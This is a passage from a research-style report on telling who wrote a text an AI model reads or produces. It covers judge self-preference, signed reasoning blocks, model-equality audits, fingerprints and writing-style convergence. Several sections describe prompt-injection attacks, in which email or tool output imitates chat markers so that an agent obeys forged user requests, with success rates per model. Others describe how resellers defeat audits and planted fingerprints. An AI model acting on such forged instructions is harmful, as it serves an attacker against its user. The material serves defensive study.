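with the same question and the same better answer as the alternative in both cases. On average, the judges' general unreliability accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant.

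The rest of the effect seems to grow with the size of the judge. These are the results for four sizes of Qwen2.5 on a set of open-ended requests:

| Parameters | Picks its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The larger judges made fewer mistakes, but a higher share of those mistakes favoured their own text. This fits G. and Lindsey's finding that larger models react more strongly to their own text, although neither experiment shows that one effect causes the other.

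Models may also share a general preference for machine-written prose. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models from 2023 and 2024 chose between descriptions written by people and by each of the five models. All five picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Across products, research papers and films, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than its general taste and the text's general appeal would predict. The difference was not statistically significant, and the true figure is probably below about 4 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and acknowledges that the question bears on its business.

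More recent studies still find some self-preference. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in seven languages, compares each judge's preferences with those of people and of six unrelated judges. Most judges favoured text by their own model or a closely related one more than the people or the unrelated judges did. In one pairing, the difference was 5.2 points. But in another study of 20 judges, which Żatuchin cites, eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Self-preference is probably real for some judges but usually much smaller than the raw figures suggest.

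### Whether copying a judge's style raises scores

If judges favour familiar prose, a competitor might gain by imitating it. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using questions about long stories and articles. Each answer was a multiple-choice option with a short explanation. The study focused on cases where the judge had chosen the wrong option and its rival had chosen the right one.

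Judge models recognized their own answers less often after two words were replaced with synonyms, and they chose the rival's correct answer more often. For Mistral Small, the share of correct verdicts rose from 26.8% to 33.5%. The same replacements had much less effect on judges that had not written the answer, so a drop in the answer's quality can't explain most of the change.

Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judge chose its own wrong answer even more often, although matching the styles should have removed its reason to prefer it. They suggest that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. The paraphrase may also have weakened the rival's argument.

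A third experiment gave some support to the idea that imitating a judge's style raises scores. The three stronger judges accepted the rival's correct option more often when it came with an explanation the judge had written. But that explanation also reflected the judge's choice of points, so the experiment doesn't isolate style. Copying a judge's wording while keeping the same content has therefore not been shown to raise scores, and in the most direct test it had the opposite effect.

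Good presentation in general seems a safer way to influence a judge. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) found that when models judged research ideas, presentation strongly affected their scores, especially for clarity and feasibility, and the models were poor at detecting differences in substance. A competitor who wants a higher score may therefore not need to know which model is judging.

### The cost of self-distrust

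A model warned about inserted text will sometimes reject text it wrote itself. Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in advance that someone might have inserted text into its answers, but told it not to second-guess itself on every turn. The warning raised the share of opposing passages after which Opus returned to its usual answer by 17 to 45 percentage points. In conversations nobody had altered, it also raised the rate at which Opus abandoned its own complete earlier replies from 1% to 12%. False alarms stayed low for the other two kinds of text.

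Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how common tampering is. Suppose someone has altered 10 of 1,000 conversations, and the warning has its largest measured benefit and cost. It would protect four or five of the altered conversations but make the model abandon a genuine reply in about 109 of the others. The two numbers would be equal only if someone had altered about one in five conversations.

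Counting conversations gives both errors equal weight, but one is often worse than the other. Needlessly changing a preference between two kinds of game does no harm, while following a forged decision to upload a company's secrets could do a great deal. But an agent on a long task builds on hundreds of its own earlier steps, so even occasional false doubts about them could add up. An operator could limit these doubts by asking the model to check its earlier reasoning only before a risky step. Nobody has shown how well that would work in agents, whose input constantly alternates between their own writing and text from elsewhere.

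## Ways to establish the source without relying on style

A model would not need to recognize its own writing if it could rely on the labels in its input. Providers and customers can also check a source without relying on how the text sounds, though each check establishes something narrower than who wrote the text.

### Markers that only the software can write

The markers between messages are reserved tokens, which have their own entries in the model's vocabulary. If someone types the same characters into a web page, the software splits them into several ordinary tokens, so the model receives something different. Edelman and colleagues explain that a model could identify the sender of a passage by going back to the last reserved token and reading the role name next to it. They prove that a network with only two layers can do this correctly, even under attack.

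Yet typed imitations of these markers fooled every model tested. The attacker in these tests controls only the output of a tool, such as the text of an email that an agent reads. The attacker words the email so that the tool's output appears to end, the agent appears to reply, and the user appears to make a new request.

A model might refuse some of these requests from anyone, so Edelman and colleagues also had the real user make them. These are the success rates for simulated office work in AgentDojo, a common test of such attacks:

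| Model | Real user asks | Forged user asks | Forged as a share of real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

The attacker in this test could put any characters into the tool's output. AgentDojo normally escapes that output, altering certain characters so that they can't pass for formatting. With that escaping on, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Opus 5. In a different format that escaped quotation marks and line breaks, forged requests succeeded about 83% as often as real ones on both models.

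In another test, the attacker's requests came from the same pool as the user's, which included tasks like forwarding an email or setting a thermostat. The forged requests succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five models and 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Training a model to ignore false roles

A forged user message can mislead a model through its content, by sounding like a user, and through its structure, by imitating the markers of a user message. Edelman and colleagues studied how training changes the effect of each, using a toy task in which words have no meaning. Users and tools draw tokens at random, each with their own frequencies. The model's replies have one set of frequencies after a user message and another after a tool message, so a network must work out who spoke last to predict a reply.

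They trained a two-layer network in three stages. It began with conversations that mostly had no markers, though a tenth had markers made of ordinary tokens. It then trained on conversations with reserved markers. In the final stage, half of the conversations contained messages whose content came from the wrong role, and the network had to go by the marker. The table shows how it handled three attacks:

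| Attack | Before the final stage | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading content | Fooled | Resists |
| Imitated markers | Resists | Fooled |
| Both together | Fooled | Still fooled in most cases |

The final stage taught the network to look at structure instead of content, but not to tell reserved markers from imitations. A small mathematical model shows why. In it, the network looks for the role name with the highest score, which, apart from a preference for recent names, is

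score = β × (1 + real + η × fake)

Here "real" is close to 1 if a reserved marker comes just before the role name, and "fake" is close to 1 if an imitation does. The constant β sets how much the score matters, and η sets how much an imitation counts. A network with η at 0 is always right, while one with η at 1 treats any imitation as real. But the last two stages contain no imitations, so "fake" is always 0 and both networks give identical answers, which means that training doesn't favour the safe one.

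Edelman and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to say whether a passage came from a tool. One copy practised on misleading content and the other on imitated markers. They tested both on attacks that neither had seen in training:

| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitated markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
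| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training against one attack gave almost no protection against the other. A developer could train against both, which the experiment did not try, but Edelman and colleagues warn that more examples don't guarantee that a model learns the correct rule. Among commercial models, imitated markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash but misleading content rarely did, while GPT-5.4 had more trouble with content. These results changed with the wording of the question, so they are a poor basis for ranking models.

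### Role signals on every token

A marker normally appears only at the edge of a message, and the model has to keep track of it over what may be thousands of tokens. Role embeddings repeat the information throughout. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the software adds another list that stands for the role:

x = e(token) + r(role)

The word "delete" then enters the model as a different list in a user's message than in a web page, and nothing an outsider types can change r. Edelman and colleagues cite two proposals of this kind. They also cite one that leaves gaps in the position numbers between messages and another that processes each role in a separate stream. All four reportedly improved resistance to malicious instructions, but none was tested on imitated markers. The added signal helps only if training makes the model use it.

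Since the software always knows the true role, it can instead check whether the model has identified the role correctly. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent a passage. This detected every attack in their test until the attacker added an instruction telling the model to say that everything came from a tool. Detection then fell to 25% on Qwen3.5-27B and to zero on Gemma 4 31B.

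They had more success with a probe that reads the model's activations, as Ye and colleagues' role probes do. They trained it on conversations made of random tokens, so that only the markers could reveal the role. If the probe classifies any token in a tool's output as part of a user's or the model's message, the software raises an alarm. On both models, the probe detected more than 99% of the attacks that had succeeded at least once in eight tries, with no false alarms in 2,156 clean runs.

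Only someone with access to the activations can run the probe, and it misses malicious instructions that don't impersonate another role. The attackers in the test did not adjust their text to evade the probe, and the study did not report separate results for imitated reasoning.

### Signed and encrypted reasoning

Markers stop outsiders from writing in the reasoning channel, but markers alone don't stop an application's developer. Many applications store the conversation themselves, including the model's earlier reasoning, and send all of it back to the provider with each request. Without a check, a developer could rewrite that reasoning, and the model would receive it labeled as its own.

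For Claude, the provider prevents this as follows:

1. Claude writes its reasoning and its answer.
2. The server encrypts the full reasoning and returns it in a field named "signature", as AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* shows this field next to one for readable text.
3. The application sends the block back with its next request, along with the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the earlier messages.
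4. The server uses the field to verify that Claude generated the block.

*Fooling around with encrypted reasoning blobs*, a post from May 2026, reports that changing the encrypted data in a reasoning block produces an error. For some accounts and models, Anthropic also rejects the request if anything before the block has changed, such as the system prompt or an earlier message. This second check matters because genuine reasoning can mislead if someone places it after a different question. If the developer removes the affected blocks, the request goes through.

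OpenAI has a similar arrangement for applications whose conversations it doesn't store. These applications can request an encrypted version of the reasoning for use in later turns, according to *websocket events* in OpenAI's developer documentation. A post on the company's developer forum, *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, shows a program adding the model's whole output, including the encrypted reasoning, to its next request. OpenAI also checks that the reasoning comes back from the same customer. Poixe, which forwards requests to OpenAI through several accounts, reports errors when encrypted reasoning created under one organization is sent from another. Poixe therefore removes the encrypted reasoning, and the model loses access to it.

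The May post concludes that both companies use authenticated encryption, in which a secret key hides the text and produces a check value that no longer matches if anyone alters the data. So Claude's blocks do not seem to contain a digital signature in the usual sense, despite the field's name. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, points out that Anthropic keeps the key and users get only a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic can therefore use the block to confirm that Claude wrote it, but a customer could not use it to prove this to a court or a journalist.

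The check applies only to blocks that arrive as reasoning. Ye and colleagues put their forgeries in user messages and web pages, where no signature is required, so the check would not have stopped those forgeries. It also doesn't verify that the reasoning was sound. If text on a malicious page leads Claude to upload a file, the reasoning behind the upload is still genuine, and the server will accept it on the next turn.

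Some of a model's real reasoning may also appear outside the signed blocks. The forum post *model reasoning appearing outside signed thinking blocks* shows code comments in which a model worked through a problem step by step, using phrases such as "Wait" and "Actually". A missing signature therefore doesn't show that someone else wrote the reasoning.

### Comparing many answers

Customers who reach a model through a reseller know which service the text came from, but the service may be running a cheaper model than it advertises. A classifier like Sun and colleagues' can detect when one company's model has been swapped for another's, but it is little use for detecting quantization, which stores a model's parameters with less precision to save money. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers to tell four models from their quantized versions.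 Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing.

A statistical test on many answers is more sensitive. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask the service and a trusted copy of the model the same questions, several times each. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they match, and combine the averages as

distance = (similarity within the trusted copy's answers) + (similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two)

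Suppose each answer is one word. The trusted copy returns "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20%, while the service returns each half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.68, two from the service with probability 0.5, and one from each also with probability 0.5. The distance is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.68 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.18. It would be zero if the two behaved identically. To test whether chance could explain the distance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the two sets of answers together, splits them at random, and counts how often the new distance is at least as large.

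With 20 to 25 questions and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected quantization or a watermark 77.4% of the time, at a false alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One service's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

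A failed test does not prove that the service swapped models, because a service that ran the right model but added a watermark could also fail. A pass is also limited evidence because the test covers only the questions it used, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) stresses in its audit of unofficial resellers.

Dishonest services can also mix real and substitute answers. If a share s of the answers comes from the substitute, the distance shrinks to s² times its full value. In the colour example, using the substitute for a fifth of the answers would reduce the distance from 0.18 to 0.0072. Cai and colleagues saw this effect on large Llama models. When a fifth of the answers came from a quantized version, the test flagged the service hardly more often than an honest one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates the share of substituted answers in such mixtures.

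A service might also recognize the auditor's questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model for its name is even less reliable, since the service can instruct it to give a different one.

### Tests that need one word per answer

The recent audits that need the fewest resources use questions with one-word answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) prompted 165 models in four languages for answers such as a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. Models are bad at producing random answers, and each has its own biases. When prompted in English for a number, Qwen3-Max returned 42 all thirty times, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often returned 47 and Llama 3.3 most often returned 53.

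Bruckner compares two models' answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are their distributions of answers and M is the average of the two,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M)

This is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The auditor averages it over all the questions and accepts the service's claim if the result is below a threshold.

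With all forty combinations of question and language, the test at its best balance of errors rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, which take about 120 one-word answers, the error rate was 10.6%. An audit of 240 answers costs a few cents at most.

At a 7.3% error rate, a failed audit has a likelihood ratio of 0.927 / 0.073, or about 13. If one service in ten runs the wrong model, a service that fails the audit has about a 59% chance of being one of them. The true figure may be lower, because Bruckner's impostors could be any other model in the collection. A dishonest reseller would more likely choose a smaller model from the same family or a quantized copy, whose answers are probably more similar to those of the advertised model.

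The choice of questions matters. When 105 models named a tree in *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), 95% of their answers were "oak", so that question would hardly help identify a model. Each model answered each question eight times, and no single pair shared enough unusual answers to stand out as related. Eight repetitions may therefore be too few to show that one model derives from another.

Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was as close to an open Qwen model as two samples from the same model usually are to each other. This is a good reason to ask Writer about the model's origin, but it doesn't prove copying.

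Comparisons between services also produce false suspicions. In 10 of 34 cases, two providers' versions of the same model were less alike than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner notes that updates or permitted quantization could explain this. The test also excludes models that always reason before answering, and it needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison.

A customer without a trusted copy can at least monitor a service for changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) searches for prompts where two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a slight change in the model can change which is more likely. This costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the text of the answers. It can reveal that the service switched models, but not whether the service was running the right model before the switch.

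All these tests depend on the service not training its model to pass them. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) shows that a provider can cheaply adapt a weaker model to imitate a stronger one well enough to pass several kinds of audit.

Stronger evidence requires the service's cooperation. If the service reveals the probabilities behind each token, a customer with a copy of the model can compare them with the copy's, though differences in hardware and software slightly change the values. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust option. The processor runs the model in a protected area and certifies which code and parameters were loaded there, so the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the service. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the output per second by less than 3%. The customer still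 needs a way to confirm that the parameters belong to the advertised model.

### Secret questions planted in a model

The owner of an open model may want to know whether a company is selling access to it without permission. Before release, the owner can train the model to give an odd reply to a secret question. If the company's service gives the same reply, it is probably running that model, because an unrelated model would be unlikely to give it.

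A company that expects such a check can usually defeat it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on ten schemes, most of which plant secret replies. Without knowing the secrets, the attackers defeated eight schemes every time, one 94% of the time and one 65% of the time, while the models remained useful to ordinary customers.

The simplest attack exploits the model's strong memorization of its secret reply. The company blocks the most probable tokens at the start of each answer. If the secret reply to a question is "Paris", the model has to start with something else, and a check for that exact reply fails. The owner can make this attack harder by accepting the word anywhere in the answer, but the company can also look for replies to which the model assigns an unusually high probability and interfere only with those.

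Some schemes use strange-looking strings as questions, which the company can filter out. Others plant a watermark that also appears in ordinary answers, so the company can learn the pattern and suppress it. So although a correct secret reply is good evidence of unauthorized use, its absence doesn't clear a company that had a motive to remove it.

### Signed records attached to text

A provider can also sign a finished text. It puts the text, the model's name and the date into a record, digitally signs the record and stores it in the document file. Anyone can check this record, unlike Claude's encrypted reasoning.

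However, the record is easily lost, for example when someone copies a paragraph from the document into an email. So is the hidden label that China requires in a file's metadata. Since most text has no signed record, a reader can't conclude anything from a missing one.

Even if the record were copied with the text, a signature on the whole document would not verify a paragraph on its own. The provider could sign each paragraph separately, but then someone could remove a warning and the remaining paragraphs would still have valid signatures. The provider could instead keep a copy of everything the model writes and look up disputed passages. This would work for copied text, and for lightly edited text if the search allowed for small differences, but the provider would have to store customers' conversations, and others would have to trust its answer.

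A valid record also doesn't prove that the model composed the text. If a user asks Claude to repeat an insult word for word, the provider's signature on the output is genuine even though the user wrote the insult. To show that, the record would have to include the user's request, which people may not want to attach to everything they publish.

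## Whether training should make styles more distinct or plainer

Signatures, markers and audits work regardless of a model's writing style, but most texts reach readers without any of them. Those readers can judge a text's origin only by its style, which a developer can change through training.

### How training creates a habit

A language model first learns to predict a huge collection of text, which produces a raw model. Later training, called post-training, usually has three parts. The model imitates demonstrations, which are sample answers written by people or other models. It learns from preference ratings, in which raters choose the answers they prefer. It also goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well on an automatic measure. Each part can add unintended habits.

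Demonstrations can pass on stock material directly. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that the researchers Hamilton and Mimno traced a cliché of machine-written fiction, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model.

A habit can also come from very few examples. When Parikh asked 105 models to pick any word, they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Before one open model, OLMo 3.1, was trained to imitate demonstrations, it never gave that answer in 199 tries. After that training, it answered "serendipity" 14% of the time, although the word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million demonstrations. Later training reduced the rate to 2%.

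Sample answers shape a model's style most easily when they match what the raw model already tends to write. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained a raw Llama model on about a thousand sample answers, including a single metaphor for each of five topics. When the metaphor was one the model already favoured, such as time as a river, the trained model used it in 48% to 92% of its answers. When the metaphor was strange, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not pick it up. But five to seven copies of a strange metaphor for time were enough for the model to adopt it, so training can introduce a new habit if the examples repeat it.

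Preference ratings reward more than quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a raw model found it more predictable. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log p_raw(answer)

where p_raw is the probability that the raw model gives the answer, and α measures the raters' taste for the familiar. Training maximizes this reward minus a penalty for moving away from the raw model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to

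p_raw(answer)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

A mild preference for familiar text can make a trained model choose an output almost every time when the raw model favored it only slightly. Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the raw model tells one 60% of the time and the other 40%. With γ at 3, the trained model tells the more familiar joke 77% of the time, and with γ at 10 it tells that joke 98% of the time.

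A preference for familiar text can't explain every habit. Rewarding predictable text should make words that raw models rarely use even rarer, yet some of the best-known habits involve such words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the raw and instruction-trained versions of a small Llama model complete 9,853 medical abstracts. The raw model used the adjective "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the trained one used it 51.4 times per million.

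Juzek and Ward suspected that raters like some of these words. They showed people 30 pairs of abstracts similar in length and content, but one abstract in each pair contained more of the words that training had made common. People preferred that version 52.4% of the time. This preference is very small, and the researchers discarded the answers of nearly half their 400 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. But preference training combines many such choices, so even a small preference among raters may lead a model to use these words much more often.

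Replacing human raters with a model might not help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that models acting as judges also favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

### How OpenAI lost control of its goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the clearest account of reinforcement learning creating a habit. It explains why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Few people worried at first, because a single mention in an answer is harmless.

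ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The word was therefore nearly 80 times as common in Nerdy answers as in the others. OpenAI then compared training answers that contained creature words with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher.

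OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy character, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion when it was not. Some of the model's answers also became demonstrations for later training, which reinforced the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's demonstrations found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

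OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, telling the model to avoid mentioning goblins. A developer can evidently remove a habit once it knows what to look for. The thousands of slight preferences that make up the rest of a fingerprint are much harder to remove because nobody has complained about them.

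### Whether models are becoming alike

If companies reward the same kinds of answers, their models might become more alike without anyone choosing a common style. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that this has already happened. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers' embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

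The average similarity between answers by two different models ranged from 71% to 82%, depending on the pair. Some answers shared exact wording. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Models also repeated themselves. For 79% of requests, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 80%.

Jiang and colleagues compared these figures only with random pairs of answers, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Most of these pairs answer different questions, so they would score low even if every model wrote identically. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the bottom of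 Jiang and colleagues' range.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Most models do compare time to a river, and 90.2% of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained did so. But people have made this comparison since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they still do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected that models had written most of them.

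Parikh's One-Word Census asks models for a single word and counts exact matches, so it doesn't need embeddings. For 20 of its 96 categories, it also compares the models' answers with those from an older study in which American students listed examples of each category. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. For trees, 95% of the models' answers were oak, compared with 31% of the students'. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14% of the students, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were orange. The students were a narrow group, surveyed around 2004, and a broader population would probably have varied more. This is better evidence of convergence than the embedding scores, though it covers only the choice of a single word, not how a model writes.

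The shared ideas seem to come mostly from the raw models, which have not yet learned to be assistants. Fortier and colleagues had three raw models complete the sentence "Time is", and the answers varied widely. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chat assistant might, each model mostly gave one answer. Llama chose a river 87% of the time, while OLMo and Qwen chose a thief 85% and 76% of the time. Parikh also found that in 56% to 68% of categories, raw models already ranked the other models' most common answer first among about six likely candidates. Demonstrations then made them choose it more consistently.

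### Similar answers in different words

Agreement about ideas doesn't make models hard to tell apart. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures of what an answer says and how it says it. For each measure, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where D_within is the average distance between two answers by the same model to the same request, D_between is that between answers by two different models, and D_random is that between answers picked at random from all models and requests. If N is 1, two models differ no more than one model differs from itself. If N is 0, they differ as much as random pairs do.

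| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.700 |
| Shared wording | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 21.57 | 38.18 | 46.46 | 0.332 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Set openings | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
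| Set closings | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Models thus give answers with similar meanings, but each model opens and closes them in its own way. Embeddings barely capture these differences. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to different requests had a similarity of 0.111 when the same model wrote both and 0.109 when different models did, so a shared style barely raised the similarity.

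The differences in style also seem to be growing. Qiu and colleagues found that from 2024 to 2026 the distance between models grew by 78% for variety of vocabulary, 85% for openings and 169% for closings, although it shrank by 10% when measured with embeddings. Individual models became more consistent with themselves on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. These trends come from fifteen fairly small open models in five families, so they may not hold for the leading commercial ones. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) also used embeddings to compare models, released over three years, and found that their answers had become more alike.

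A classifier can use differences in style to tell models apart even when every answer makes the same point. Two models that both compare time to a river may still use "the" at different rates, and many such small differences add up, as they did between Hamilton's writing and Madison's.

Modarres and colleagues tested this on real answers, taking half of their prompts from the collection that Jiang and colleagues had used to show convergence. Using only word and letter counts, they identified which of eight models had written an answer 80% of the time. Accuracy with embeddings was only 66%, because most of an embedding reflects the question. It rose to 84% when the researchers subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' answers to the same question. The models' answers are therefore similar mostly because they share a subject, and the remaining differences identify the models quite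 well.

### Four policies compared

Nobody appears to have trained otherwise similar models to write more or less distinctively and then measured how often forgeries of each style succeed, so claims about which style would be safer are inferences.

The closest experiment used human styles. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six models to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. For each reviewer, a model read three of their reviews and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations passed as the reviewer's own work 32.5% of the time, while no other model's passed more than 2.5% of the time. Gemini did so well partly because it copied about 700 whole sentences from the samples.

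Gupta and Ishihara found that the best predictor of a successful imitation was how consistently the reviewer wrote, and that distinctiveness was not a reliable predictor. They tested only a narrow range of consistency, because they had chosen the 100 most consistent of more than 2,000 reviewers. If the result carries over to models, making a model's style blander would not by itself make it safer from forgery, and the growing self-consistency that Qiu and colleagues measured would be more of a concern than distinctiveness.

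Developers could give a model a distinct style, a plain style shared by all companies, a style that varies between sessions, or a plain style with a keyed watermark. The table lists the likely effects of each.

| Affected | Distinct style | Plain common style | Style varied between sessions | Plain style with watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside classifier | More accurate on unaltered text | Less accurate, but some fingerprint remains | Needs samples of every variant | Can't read the mark without the provider's help |
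| Forger | Has obvious habits to copy | Has fewer habits to add | Can copy whichever variant is easiest | Has to learn the mark or edit marked text |
| Model reading its own context | Notices clumsy insertions but not good copies | Depends more on labels | Might notice text written before the session | Can't read the mark either |
| Tracing of copies | Resemblance is a reason to investigate | Resemblance means little | A copy may learn a blend of styles | The key holder can test for the mark |
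| User | Gets a familiar voice, including its tics | Gets fewer distractions and less character | Gets an unpredictable voice unless they choose it | Gets plain prose but has to trust the provider |

Companies would need to cooperate to create a plain common style. If only one company removed bold type and stock openings from its model's writing, the absence of these features would help identify the model. Even full cooperation might not be enough. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on identical data can still develop different fingerprints because of randomness in training.

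Varying a model's style between sessions hinders the classifier more than it hinders a forger. If a model uses ten styles, the classifier has to accept all ten as genuine, so a forger can succeed by imitating any of them. The provider could record which style it used in each session. A forger who claimed that a text came from a particular session would then have a one in ten chance of picking the right style, which is far weaker protection than a watermark.

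It is also unclear how much a style can vary. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery. One measure of the answers' variety more than tripled, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues got 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in creative writing by asking models for several answers and the probability of each.

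Training might achieve more than prompting. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods that reward rare but good answers or train on many valid ones. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can make a model's output either more or less varied. But this variety may not remove the fingerprint, since a classifier can learn the habits that the variants share. OpenAI's goblins also suggest that habits from one separately trained style show up in others.

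The best argument for varying a model's style between sessions is that it could help the model recognize text it didn't write. An attacker who hides text in a web page has to write it before the session starts, without knowing which style the model will use. If the model treated text in any other style as written by someone else, most such attacks might fail. This would not stop an attacker who can read the conversation and reply to it, and nobody has tested whether a model can use a temporary style in this way.

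A watermark works with any style, but a plain style can weaken it if it makes word choices more predictable. In the simplest SynthID-Text tournament, a choice between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40% carried the mark 62% of the time, compared with 50% in unmarked text. If preference training sharpens those probabilities to 77% and 23%, as with the two jokes, the figure falls to about 59%. The detector then needs nearly twice as many such choices to reach the same confidence. A developer who wants both plain prose and a strong watermark should therefore remove the tics but leave the model free to choose between synonyms.

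### The case for a distinct style

Most people who pass off a model's text as their own, or publish it without saying so, don't disguise it as another model's, so a distinct style lets teachers, journalists and researchers identify the source without the provider's help. Distinct styles might also reduce mistaken accusations when a text comes from a model outside the known candidates, if every model wrote differently enough for a classifier to detect that the text matched none of them.

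The benefit of a more distinct style depends heavily on how common forgery is. Suppose such a style raised the accuracy of Yuan and colleagues' classifiers on unaltered text from 85.9% to 99%. The table shows how this would change the likelihood ratio of a verdict that names the model. The last column assumes that the more distinct style also makes forgery easier.

| Share of other models' texts that are forgeries | Present style | More distinct, forging still 60.8% | More distinct, forging 80% |
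|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 297 | 297 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 15.5 | 11.9 |
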